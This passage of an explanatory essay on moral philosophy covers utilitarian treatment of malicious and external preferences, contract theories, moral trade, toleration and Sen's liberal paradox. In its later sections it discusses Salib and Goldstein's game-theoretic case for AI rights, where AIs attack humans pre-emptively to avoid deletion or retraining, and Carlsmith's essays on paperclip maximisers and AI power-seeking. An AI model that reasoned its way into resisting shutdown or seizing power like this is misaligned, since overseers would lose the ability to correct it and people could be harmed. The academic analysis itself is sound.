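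Hare accepts that if a Nazi's desire to have no Jews around were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, "it ought to be satisfied". He thinks it obvious that no actual Nazi had such intense desires. He also thinks our horror at the conclusion proves nothing, because moral thinking has two levels. In everyday life, people are short of time and information and prone to deceive themselves, so they need simple principles that they cannot break without repugnance. The second level is calm, fully informed thought that gives equal weight to everyone's preferences. People use it to choose principles for the situations they are likely to meet, rather than for a Nazi with such extreme desires.

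He says much the same about sadists. The victim's suffering normally outweighs the sadist's pleasure, sadists can often find other pleasures or be cured, and letting them act on their desires has enormous side effects.

Chang replies that the Nazi's desire need not be extraordinary if there are enough Nazis and few enough Jews. A large majority with a strong dislike of a tiny minority is a realistic case. Harsanyi himself made this objection to Hare in 1988. Chang adds that although our intuitions *could* mislead us in unusual cases, Hare has not shown that they do here. The problem also arises in cases less extreme than genocide. Racist preferences of ordinary strength might decide a close choice about whether to segregate a school or restrict immigration.

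### Whether the exclusion is principled

Harsanyi's filter avoids these results, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of his theory. If what is good for X depends only on what X wants, then seeing Y suffer can be good for X, and goodwill towards X would seem to favour it. In *Evil pleasure*, Law asks whether the sadist is better off or merely feels satisfied. If he is no better off despite getting what he truly wants, preference autonomy is false. Rather than deny the benefit, Harsanyi gives it no weight, so "social utility" is no longer the sum of what is good for people. Somebody then has to make a moral judgement about which benefits matter, although relying on preferences was meant to make such judgements unnecessary.

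Harsanyi's filter also conflicts with his axioms. Suppose an envious man would like one petal to fall from his rival's roses, and nobody else, including the rival, cares either way. The Pareto principle implies that it would be better if the petal fell, but if envy does not count, it would be no better. Harsanyi could apply the Pareto principle only to preferences that pass the filter, but then he needs some other argument for the filter.

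He does have a principled reason to treat malicious preferences differently, and it comes from the attitude of goodwill. Somebody who feels goodwill towards both X and Y may have to choose which of them gets a house, and can regret disappointing X. If X merely wants Y to be homeless, disappointing X gives no comparable cause for regret, because Y's misfortune is the object of X's wish rather than a side effect of competing for the house. One can draw this distinction without deciding whether X's other values are sensible, but neither the equal-chance test nor the axioms would have produced it.

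Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences, among which he lists resentment, is harder to apply. A woman whose business partner cheated her may want to see him punished, and one could call this malice or a desire for justice. The choice depends on whether he deserves punishment, which her preferences cannot settle. The exclusion therefore depends on a theory of which interests are legitimate, and Harsanyi did not have one. In a footnote, he mentions Leonard Nelson, a German philosopher who held that only *legitimate* interests have a claim on us. Harsanyi regrets that Nelson gave no clear criterion of legitimacy, and says that a satisfactory theory would be a major step forward.

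### Dworkin's external preferences

Harsanyi's filter doesn't exclude the zealot's preferences, because he wishes nobody ill. If there are enough zealots, their combined preferences could outweigh those of the few who want to live differently.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion, which Chang discusses at length. A *personal* preference is for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity. An *external* preference is about which goods and opportunities other people get. A white applicant to a segregated law school may favour segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin would count only personal preferences. The zealot's wish to follow his creed would count, but his wish that his neighbours follow it would not. (Preferences about other people's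 private lives also give rise to a theorem of Amartya Sen's about liberty.)

One of Dworkin's arguments is that counting external preferences is double counting. Suppose two children need the same dose of medicine and each would gain 10 units from it. One is an orphan. The other has five relatives, each of whom wants her to have it with a strength of 3. If everything counts, the second child wins by 25 to 10 because more people love her. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving out the relatives' wishes would undercount the relatives. Chang thinks Dworkin's charge assumes what it needs to prove, since including these wishes is double counting only if we have already decided that they should not count at all.

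Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, suggests a compromise. If seeing the child well would make the relatives happier, that happiness should count, but their pure concern for her welfare should not. This is sensible for the two children, but it does not exclude the enjoyment that the onlookers get from the torment.

Dworkin also argues from the utilitarian belief that everybody's preferences deserve equal weight. A Nazi wants Jews' preferences to count for less, and Dworkin thinks utilitarians cannot claim that their own theory is true while remaining neutral about a preference that contradicts it. Chang doubts that doing both is contradictory. One can think the Nazi's theory false and still count his preference, much as an official counts votes for a party he despises. But such a utilitarian would be making some people worse off to satisfy a doctrine he rejects, and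 would have become "a political pollster". Dworkin's argument would also rule out the political preferences of everybody who isn't a utilitarian, including egalitarians, which may be more than he wanted.

Chang nevertheless accepts the distinction, arguing that favouring some people over others conflicts with the impartial outlook behind utilitarianism. Harsanyi also came to favour excluding all external preferences, including kind ones.

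Sorting preferences this way may be impossible in practice. Dworkin, in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), defends a right not to lose liberties or opportunities just because others think one's way of life ignoble or wrong, or are disgusted by it for that reason. But he acknowledges that people who object to pornographic posters usually have mixed motives, and that we lack even the vocabulary to separate taste from moral disapproval. The collector's neighbours might have the same difficulty saying why they want his boxes out of sight.

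### The man who counts blades of grass

After malicious and meddling wishes are excluded, some harmless but very odd aims remain. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls imagines a man who makes a living by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls says we would first look for another explanation, such as a neurosis. But if the man really enjoys only this, and there is no feasible way to change him, Rawls concludes that his good lies in a life built around counting grass.

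Hedonists and preference utilitarians can agree, because the man enjoys counting and also wants to do it. They would disagree if he counted without pleasure but still cared about it more than anything. The philosopher G. E. Moore thought some states of mind, such as appreciating art or enjoying friendship, were valuable in themselves. Moore could say that the man was missing something even if the man never felt that he was. Harsanyi doubts that anyone could prove people *ought* to want such states of mind if they do not.

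In his later paper, Harsanyi gives one ground for discounting an odd aim, which is that some preferences are "spurious". His examples include the preferences of neurotics who wash their hands astonishingly often and of people who talk themselves into fashionable tastes. The danger is that people will call any aim they don't understand a compulsion.

Harsanyi's treatment of drug addicts suggests a safeguard against paternalism. He holds that their real interests depend on their own judgement after careful reflection, whether they decide to break the habit or to keep it. He thinks compulsive washing is contrary to what the washer really wants. But if the man who counts blades of grass has thought calmly about his life and would keep it as it is, his neighbours have no basis in Harsanyi's theory for telling him he has mistaken his own good, let alone for curing him by force. This test is harder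 to apply to people who have never reflected in this way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in discussing Hare, it may be impossible to determine what someone would want if he were fully informed.

### Replacement by something better

Giving full weight to the grass counter's welfare does not protect him from being killed and replaced. Sen and Williams complain that utilitarians treat persons as locations of utility, much as someone studying a country's petrol consumption treats individual petrol tanks. Suppose the grass counter enjoys 60 units of happiness. If somebody painlessly killed him and created another being who enjoyed 90, total happiness would rise by 30. Neither Harsanyi's filter nor Dworkin's would prevent this, because the gain is the newcomer's own innocent enjoyment.

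Smart considers replacing most of humanity with a larger population of contented sheep and pigs. He says this could never become a live issue because nobody would have any chance of getting it adopted. This predicts what people would accept, but doesn't show that the replacement would be wrong. Carlsmith argues that a classical utilitarian with enough power would have reason to turn everybody into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. For the victims, this would be little better than being turned into paperclips by an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible.

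A preference utilitarian has a further reason not to kill the grass counter. He wants to go on living and counting, and killing him would frustrate that wish even if he felt nothing. But a preference utilitarian must weigh his wish against other preferences. If the preferences of beings who do not yet exist also count, enough of them could outweigh it. Hare thought that they do count, because someone who is glad to exist should, other things being equal, favour creating others like himself. Harsanyi preferred to maximise average utility instead of the total, but replacing people with happier ones raises the average too.

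Harsanyi's best defence is that utilitarians should choose general rules and keep to them, instead of calculating for each act. If people broke promises whenever it did slightly more good, nobody could rely on a promise, and many useful arrangements would collapse. A rule that let people kill whenever a replacement would be happier would do far more damage, because everyone would live in fear. So the best rules give people stable rights, which others may infringe only in very rare and special cases.

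This gives people real protection in ordinary life, but only if there are survivors who would know about the killing and feel less secure. If someone could replace a whole population at once and without warning, nobody would live in fear, and there would be no survivors whose useful arrangements could collapse. The usual reasons for the rule against killing would then be missing, though each person killed would have as strong a complaint as any other victim.

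## Obligations that rest on agreement

The man who counts grass could object to being replaced because he never agreed to it and gains nothing from it. Contract theories start from such objections. In these theories, what agents owe one another depends on the terms they have accepted or could accept, so working out their obligations does not require judging whose values are better or adding one person's welfare to another's.

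Two very different theories base moral obligations on agreement. On the bargaining view, duties are terms that each side accepts because it expects to benefit from them. On Scanlon's view, known as contractualism, duties come from principles that no one could reasonably reject, and a person can have a claim under them even with nothing to offer in return.

### Duties as the terms of a bargain

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version of the bargaining view in *Leviathan* (1651). He imagined people living without a government, each free to do whatever he thought would keep him alive. Even the weakest could kill the strongest, by stealth or with help, so everyone had reason to fear everyone else. Each therefore had reason to give up some freedom if the others would do the same. They did not have to like one another or share a creed, as long as they all preferred peace to war.

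It is harder to explain why people would keep a bargain that benefits both sides than why they would make one. David Hume describes two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Both would gain if they helped each other, but the one who has to help first expects nothing in return, so he stays at home and both lose their harvests. Thomas Hobbes's remedy was a ruler strong enough to punish people who broke their word.

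David Gauthier looked for a remedy in people's characters instead. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he contrasts someone who breaks an agreement whenever it pays with someone who keeps fair agreements with people she expects to keep theirs. If others can tell the two apart better than by guessing, they will help the second with her harvest and leave the first to manage alone. Even a selfish person therefore has reason to become someone who does not cheat. (A very good actor might do better still, which is a weakness in the argument.)

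Gauthier also proposes a rule for dividing the gains. Suppose the collector and his neighbour could share a workshop. He could gain at most 10 units, measured by its value to him, and she could gain at most 40, measured by its value to her. They cannot both get their maximum, so each has to concede part of it, and Gauthier's rule makes the largest proportion that anyone concedes as small as possible. If every compromise between the two extremes is available, each gives up half, leaving him with 5 and her with 20. The rule avoids Harsanyi's problem of comparing one person's units with another's because it compares only proportions.

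The result depends on where the bargaining starts. Gauthier excludes from a party's starting point anything it gained by making the other worse off. In his example, masters free their slaves and expect them to go on serving voluntarily, since everyone would be better off without the coercion. The freed slaves have no reason to keep to terms they would have accepted only under threat of force. This seems right, but the masters might ask why they should give up a starting point they were strong enough to defend.

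### Harman on harming and helping

Gilbert Harman's *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) presents morality as an implicit agreement, in which the members of a group intend to act in certain ways on the understanding that the others intend to do so too. Harman uses this to explain why most people think, as Foot does, that the duty not to harm is much stronger than the duty to help. Rich and poor alike gain from a rule against harming people. A strong rule of mutual aid would be less favorable to the rich and strong, who would do most of the helping and seldom need help. Bargaining between the two groups would probably produce a strict rule against harm and a much weaker one about aid.

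*Reply to Harman* (1980), in the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*, objects that Harman's explanation of why the duty not to harm is more urgent than the duty to help would make people less inclined to believe that it is. Someone who accepted the explanation would learn that nothing in the nature of harming makes it worse than failing to help, and that the duty to help is weaker because the rich would not agree to more than a token one. Harman answered that the objection assumes relativism is false. He has a point, because a relativist recognises no standard outside all agreements by which to call this one a swindle. But Harman explains only why a poor man has these terms, not whether he *should* accept them.

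Lomasky points out in *Harman's Moral Relativism* that Harman's theory applies only to moral judgements that a particular person ought or ought not to do something. Harman thinks these judgements imply that the person has a reason to comply. One of his examples is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up respecting the other members of the organisation and despising everyone else. We can call him a menace and try to stop him, but Harman thinks it would be odd to say that he ought not to kill his next victim, because he is not party to any agreement that gives him a reason to refrain. Harman says the same about visitors from outer space who care nothing for human life.

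The collector does fairly well on the bargaining view. He and his neighbours all gain from a rule against theft, even if they find his boxes silly. But they owe him help when he runs out of money only if they too would gain from a scheme that helps people in his position.

A zealot will accept a truce while his opponents are strong enough to resist him, but has less reason to keep it once they are weak. An ordinary murderer gains from a rule against killing, since somebody might want to kill him. If he cares more about his rival's death than his own safety, no bargain may be possible, and his neighbours can only guard against him. If obligations rest on agreement, he would then owe his victim nothing, which is hard to accept.

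### Principles that no one could reasonably reject

Scanlon set out his alternative in *Contractualism and utilitarianism*, an essay in Sen and Williams's collection. He proposes that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of rules that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced general agreement".

In this formula, "informed" excludes agreement that rests on superstition or false beliefs about the consequences of actions. "Unforced" excludes agreement that someone accepts under threat, or on poor terms because the other side can hold out longer. The rich in Harman's story therefore could not get their way simply by refusing to compromise. What counts as "reasonable" depends on the aim of finding principles that others with the same aim could accept. Someone with this aim could not reasonably reject a principle just because it burdened him if every alternative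 would burden somebody else much more.

Scanlon asks what people could reasonably *reject*, rather than what they could reasonably accept, because unusually self-sacrificing people might reasonably accept terrible hardship for the good of others. But they could also reasonably refuse, and this is enough to cast doubt on a principle that demanded the sacrifice.

Contractualism also differs from Harsanyi's equal-chance test. Suppose one arrangement gives people the highest average welfare but leaves a few in misery, while another leaves nobody nearly as badly off. Harsanyi's test favours the first. Scanlon points out that the few could still reasonably reject it, depending on how bad their position is and how much others would have to give up to improve it. He compares one person's complaint with another's rather than adding up the complaints on each side.

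In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagines that Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, receiving very painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his. The same reasoning would protect the householder whose torture would shorten everybody's journey.

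Contractualism has more trouble with cases where the number of people affected seems to matter. If a rescuer can save either one stranger or five, each of the six has the same complaint against being left to die, and comparing the complaints one by one does not favour the five. Scanlon argues that any of the five could object to a principle that ignored the extra lives, since it would treat the case as though only one person were on each side. Critics reply that this argument adds together different people's complaints, which contractualism is meant to avoid.

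Another objection is that Scanlon's theory relies on a notion of reasonableness that already contains the moral judgements the theory is meant to explain. Scanlon accepts that he has not reduced this notion to anything simpler, such as self-interest, and says he wants only to describe it clearly and show how other parts of morality depend on it. This makes his theory less ambitious than that of Gauthier, who tries to derive moral duties from reasons that even selfish people have.

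Scanlon, a contractualist, says that someone may rationally desire many things that other people need not treat as legitimate interests. The collector could reasonably reject a rule that let neighbours seize his boxes, since everyone has reason to want some control over their own possessions, but his neighbours could reject a rule that made them pay for more boxes. If he were starving and they could feed him with little sacrifice, he could reject a rule that let them ignore him, even if they would never need his help.

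A zealot cannot justify a principle that lets whoever is in power impose a creed, because he would reject that principle if he were out of power. He may say that only the *true* creed should have this power. His opponents could say the same, although he would deny that their claim is as good as his. Rawls would call his doctrine unreasonable if it led him to refuse fair terms.

The murderer's case is simpler, because anyone could reasonably reject principles that allowed people to kill for pleasure. His lack of interest in finding principles others could accept does not exempt him. Scanlon thinks a moral requirement can apply to someone even if complying would serve none of his present desires or interests. So Harman's hired killer wrongs his victim, though telling him so may not dissuade him.

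### Trading between moral views

People who disagree about morality can also make actual deals. *Moral Trade* (Toby Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade that is possible because the parties have different moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, but he thinks animals do not matter morally and eats meat because it is convenient. He agrees to become a vegetarian, and in return she agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty, instead of her usual $100 or so a year.

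Suppose that 1% of Victoria's income is $500, so the deal adds $400 a year. One might represent their views, including the costs to themselves, with these invented scores:

| Change | Victoria's score | Paul's score |
|---|---|---|
| Paul gives up meat | +10 | −2 |
| Victoria gives $400 more | −3 | +5 |
| Both | +7 | +3 |

Neither would make the change alone, because Paul would lose 2 points and Victoria would lose 3. If both change, each gains by their own standards. Their points need not measure the same thing, and neither has to persuade the other about animals or poverty.

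People can trade even when they are on opposite sides of an issue. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like. This can work even if each of them thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca would then see the two campaign donations together as equal to a single $500 donation to her side. She should still prefer the deal if she thinks a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as in her campaign. Two zealots with rival creeds could likewise agree to fund something they both value instead of their pamphlets.

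Victoria has to trust Paul not to eat steak when she is away. Ord calls this factual trust, and suggests that people could show receipts or put down a deposit they would lose if they cheated. She also has to trust that Paul was not about to give up meat anyway, which Ord calls counterfactual trust. Receipts cannot prove this, and Paul himself may not know. What someone would have done anyway is easiest to judge over short periods and between friends. Ord also notes that someone who thinks it is always wrong to lie or break a promise makes a good trading partner, but under most forms of consequentialism a person should break a deal if this did more good and nobody would find out.

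The parties also have to measure their gains against what would have happened without a deal, which gives some people a reason to make that alternative worse. Ord imagines someone who starts eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. The murderer could use the same tactic more successfully by offering to spare his rival for a fee. Once he has made the threat, paying him might leave everyone better off than refusing would. But if people are known to pay, more of them will receive threats.

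Ord thinks people would stop making offers of this kind if they believed such offers did more harm than good. This is too optimistic, because the man whose life is at stake gets the whole benefit of the payment, while the harm of encouraging other extortionists falls mostly on strangers. Gauthier's rule about starting points is more helpful here because it does not let the murderer count refraining from murder as a contribution to the bargain. The rule cannot stop him from asking for payment, however, and some bargains may be too immoral to make even when both sides would gain.

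A trade that suits both parties may also be bad for someone else. Ord acknowledges that a trade is guaranteed to be an improvement only in the view of the people who make it. For example, two zealots might agree to stop fighting each other and instead persecute the followers of a third creed.

### Those too weak to bargain

The bargaining view has more serious trouble with people who have nothing to offer and cannot threaten anybody. Hume did not believe that society began with a contract, but he thought rules of justice exist because they are useful to people who have to live together. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he asks us to imagine rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make us feel the effects of their resentment. He concludes that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice,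 strictly speaking, would not restrain us, and that they could own no property and have no rights against us.

Hume says that this is plainly our situation with animals. He adds that Europeans' great superiority over American Indians tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The word "imagine" suggests he thought they were mistaken. But if strength is what matters, their only mistake was to overestimate the Indians' weakness, and that hardly seems to be what was wrong with the conquest of the Americas.

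Gauthier similarly accepts that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality that depends on mutual benefit. Defenders of the bargaining view can reply that stronger people often love someone who is weak and will bargain on their behalf. They can add that anyone may become weak through illness or age, and so has reason to agree to protections now. These replies cover many people, but not an unloved orphan with a lifelong disability or a stranger from another planet.

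Allen Buchanan named the underlying disagreement in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990). On the reciprocity view, only those who can contribute to a cooperative scheme have claims of justice on the others in it, though on a purely self-interested version of the view, the ability to do harm may count as well. On the subject-centred view, these claims depend on features of the individual, such as needs or the capacity to suffer, regardless of whether the individual is useful or dangerous.

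Buchanan also points out that people's ability to contribute depends partly on how others have arranged their cooperation. A man who cannot read may be a valuable worker in a farming village but unemployable in a city of offices. If the city's residents say they owe him nothing because he contributes nothing, they are relying on a fact they helped create. Reciprocity covers only what contributors owe each other once an arrangement exists, so the residents cannot use it to judge whether they should have arranged things differently.

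Contractualism is on the subject-centred side. Scanlon thinks it very implausible that morality gives no protection to those who cannot return a benefit, or to those who cannot observe moral constraints. He asks instead whether it makes sense to speak of justifying an action *to* a being. This requires that things can go well or badly for the being, in ways that we can compare with our own good, and that it has a point of view. A tomato plant can flourish or wither, but there is nothing it is like to be one. A being that can feel pain seems to meet both conditions, and a trustee could object on behalf of one that cannot speak for itself. Scanlon leaves open whether these conditions are enough.

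Contractualism gives the amoral visitor more than Kant's theory did. If the visitor minds losing its shed, we may have to justify taking it, even though the visitor would never think of justifying anything to us. If the visitor has no experiences, contractualism probably leaves it out. The bargaining view might then offer it more, since a being can make and keep a deal without feeling anything.

### Rights for AI systems as a way to keep the peace

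In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply the bargaining view to AI systems whose aims humans do not share. They argue that humans should let such systems make contracts, own property and sue people who injure them. Corporations already have these rights. The argument depends only on how the systems would behave, not on whether they are conscious or can suffer.

In law, an AI system is at present the property of whoever made it. If its goals differ from its owner's, the owner has reason to delete or retrain it, and the authorities would take the owner's side. A system that can foresee this has reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players, each of whom can attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side for good. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell:

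| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The AIs do better by attacking whatever the humans do. If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. If the humans don't attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. The same is true for the humans, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of problem that made Hume's farmers lose their harvests.

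Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be deleted would be too fragile to solve the problem. Suppose humans exploit AIs but grant them enough protection to make obeying worth 1,500 to them, which leaves the humans with 3,500. The AIs then do better by obeying than by attacking, which would bring them 1,000, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, they would still have to hand over at least 1,000 to keep the AIs from attacking. That would leave them with at most 2,999, so no version of the right would suit both sides. Humans would also give something up whenever they honoured such a right, which gives AIs reason to doubt that they will.

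A treaty not to fight would not help either, since there might be no court left to enforce it after one side broke it. Salib and Goldstein instead rely on ordinary trade. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In their model, a court can enforce each exchange, and each exchange brings each side 3 units. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001 units, slightly more than it could have won by a successful surprise attack.

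This arithmetic does not account for players valuing later gains less than earlier ones. If the discount is too steep, no number of exchanges is enough, although Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. If each exchange is worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.01, or 300. For the total to exceed 5,000, the discount has to be below 0.06% per exchange. That might be realistic if there were thousands of exchanges a day, but an impatient AI or company could still prefer to attack.

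Each side also has to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack is still an equilibrium in their final model, meaning that neither side would gain by changing course alone. If lasting trade is worth 5,001, an AI does better by trading than by attacking only if it is about 99.9% sure that humans will trade. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. They therefore recommend granting the rights early, while humans could still safely refuse, because this would be a sacrifice and hence a convincing sign of peaceful intentions.

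Evidence from India and Israel suggests that trade promotes peace among humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they concern people, who need similar things and cannot copy themselves.

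Whether rights could keep the peace between humans and AIs depends on the balance of power. Salib and Goldstein distinguish weak AIs, which humans can reliably control, from AIs strong enough to defeat humanity with little loss to themselves. Rights could keep the peace only with AIs in between, which have some chance of winning a war but would risk a great deal by starting one. For this to work, those AIs must also continue to gain from dealing with humans, even if they can do every job better than humans can.

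Salib and Goldstein think an AI might have reason to trade with humans even for work it could do itself. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of billable work, so she pays a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might hire humans to look after its servers so that it could spend all its computing power on primes. This works if the AI is short of computer chips, which people do not need to live. But if it is short of energy, which people do need, it has reason to take the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark".

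The lawyer's example also assumes that she cannot rob her accountant. Even if hiring humans is cheaper for AIs than doing the work themselves, seizing everything humans own might be better still for them. Salib and Goldstein recognise this, and rely on war being risky and destructive as well as on the gains from trade. They would make war riskier and more destructive, for example with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs took over.

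AIs might use their earnings to become strong enough to win a war against humans. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights there would be a war anyway, so at worst rights would delay it until humans could not win. They would reduce this danger by forbidding AIs to invest in weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight, and by denying them rights to reproduce freely or keep their activities private. AIs with property would have something to lose by breaking these rules. But the rules must take effect before AIs become too powerful for humans to enforce them, and the reply holds only if denying AIs rights would lead to war. If humans could control the AIs, or avoid building them, granting them rights might create a new danger.

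If an AI were strong enough, humans would be in the position of Hume's weaker creatures. Salib and Goldstein say that granting or withholding AI rights would then make no difference to human survival. On the bargaining view, the AI would also owe humans nothing. Contractualism implies that killing humans would still wrong them, but this would deter the AI only if it cared whether it could justify its actions to them.

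## Toleration and protected spheres

Philosophers usually say that people tolerate something when they object to it and could interfere with it, but hold back for a reason they think outweighs the objection. Toleration differs from bargaining, which works best between parties that can hurt or help each other. It matters most when one party is stronger, because people can tolerate only what they have some power to stop.

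A neighbour who finds the collector's stacks of boxes charming does not tolerate them, since she has nothing against them. A zealot whose enemies have surrounded his town is not being tolerant either if he leaves them alone only because he lacks the power to act against them.

Toleration can seem odd because it implies that permitting something wrong is sometimes right. The usual answer is that the reason for not interfering does not cancel the objection. A woman can think that her neighbour is wasting his life and also that he has a right to. A harder puzzle concerns a racist who despises his neighbours but makes himself leave them in peace. He fits the definition of toleration, and the more he despises them, the more tolerant he seems to be. Some philosophers conclude that only objections with some reasonable basis count. On this view, the racist should give up his objection rather than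 get better at overriding it, and the same may be true of some people who dislike the collector's hobby.

### Mill's harm principle

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the best-known rule for when not to interfere with other people. In the passage Chang quotes, Mill says that society may coerce one of its members only to stop him harming others. "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Others may reason or plead with him, but not compel him. Mill was as worried about the pressure of public opinion as about the law.

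*J. S. Mill’s Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) explains that Mill distinguishes a person's interests from their preferences, and that only damage to other people's interests limits what someone may do. If frustrating people's preferences also counted as harm, the collector would harm every neighbour who would rather look at a lawn, and the principle would protect almost nothing. Mill extends the same freedom to groups, so people who love paperclips may also form a club.

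Mill denied that a person's attachment to his own opinion is on a par with someone else's offence at it. He compared the first to an owner's wish to keep his purse and the second to a thief's wish to take it. The comparison is apt, but it assumes we already know which matters are a person's own, as we know who owns the purse.

Mill applied his principle to people whose way of life he disliked. The Mormons of Utah practised polygamy, which he thought oppressed women, and some of his contemporaries wanted to suppress it by force. Mill replied that the Mormons had gone to a remote place, that the women had entered these marriages voluntarily, and that anyone dissatisfied was free to leave. He accepted that opponents could send missionaries, but he did not think one community had a right to force another to be civilised.

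Yet Mill also exempted whole societies that he considered "backward", and accepted despotism over "barbarians" if its aim was to improve them. This is a serious weakness, because anyone powerful enough to interfere with a foreign way of life can usually persuade himself that he is more civilised.

Mill's reasons for the principle included human fallibility and the value of letting people try different ways of living. As a utilitarian, he defended liberty for its long-run benefits to people, so he had to hope that respecting their spheres would rarely conflict with promoting their welfare.

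### Carlsmith on boundaries

Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024) applies this tradition to agents much stranger than the Mormons. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned that a powerful AI system might have goals unrelated to human ones. His standard example is a paperclip maximiser like Clippy.

Carlsmith thinks humans differ from the maximiser in more than having nicer things to fill the universe with. He recalls an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens, whose society he would like to change. They agreed that Fridman would not slaughter the aliens to get out, even if he could. A preference for a universe full of happiness does not explain this on its own, because the aliens' bodies are not an efficient way to produce happiness. Carlsmith explains it by proposing that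 nice agents give some weight to what others want for its own sake. He thinks humans should try to be agents that aliens would not be afraid to create.

He then distinguishes the fear that such AI systems might kill people and steal their property from the fear that they might merely gain enough power for their values, rather than human ones, to shape the future. Ordinary morality has firm rules about killing and stealing, and it allows strong measures in self-defence, but it offers much less guidance on the second fear.

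The example of the law-abiding paperclip-lovers isolates the second fear. A liberal would ask whether they break any laws or hurt anyone, and if not, would leave them alone, as he would a neighbor who gets drunk and watches bad television. Carlsmith describes the world as divided into spheres that belong to different agents, such as their bodies, homes and property. Wanting these boundaries respected, with no theft or forced deals, doesn't count as meddling, but being annoyed that someone fills his own garage with paperclips does.

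Many theories of value encourage meddling preferences, which are preferences about how other people live, because they rank whole worlds, including the details of everyone's private life. A utilitarian might regret that a man watches television when he would get more pleasure from Mozart. Someone can accept such a ranking and still think it gives them no authority over how another person spends their evenings.

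A protected sphere does not cover everything done inside it, so nobody may torture a child even in their own home. Carlsmith points out that when breaking into someone's sphere seems justified, the aim is often to stop a violation of someone else's. In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, humans decide to use force against aliens who eat their own conscious, suffering children. Carlsmith contrasts these aliens with a peaceful civilisation that uses all its resources to make paperclips and contains no suffering, though little happiness. He thinks someone who woke up there with the power to take over should mostly leave it alone.

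Carlsmith then makes the case harder by supposing that the paperclip-lovers are cleverer and better organised than everyone else. They grow rich through honest trade, which also benefits their neighbours, and in a few decades they will control most of humanity's resources. Everyone else will keep a very large garden, but nearly all the galaxies within reach will become paperclips. Carlsmith considers this a catastrophic waste, but he also thinks it is very different from being murdered and robbed.

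People can resist such a future by defending their own boundaries against an attacker, by competing within the rules with others who want something else (as two countries might race to settle an uninhabited island), or by breaking the rules themselves to get more of what they like. Carlsmith argues that much talk of "different values" blurs these distinctions. Competing for an unclaimed galaxy does not justify the methods people may use against an invader. The more differences in values we accept as grounds for force, the more we must expect either violence or uniformity.

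The argument is persuasive about what the difference in values alone justifies. But Carlsmith stipulates that we somehow *know* the paperclip-lovers will go on obeying the law once nobody can make them. A commenter on the essay points out that a ruthless agent can also build a reputation for following norms, then seize power when it can get away with it. Real neighbours would have to decide how much risk to accept before the others became too strong to resist, and the essay gives them little guidance.

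Carlsmith also thinks toleration can require sharing power. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should carry out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, instead of what its programmers wanted. His reasons included fairness and not being a jerk. Carlsmith argues that if AI systems that matter morally share the world with us by the time such an AI is built, the same reasons plausibly support giving them a say. One could object that including their values would make the future worse by human standards, but the programmers could object to including many humans on similar grounds.

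### Sen's theorem

Liberals who give each person the final say within a protected sphere usually also accept that one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it. The economist Amartya Sen proved that these ideas can conflict. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), he imagined two men, Prude and Lewd, with one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

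| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prude** | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| **Lewd** | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but would rather suffer through it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy Prude's discomfort at reading it even more.

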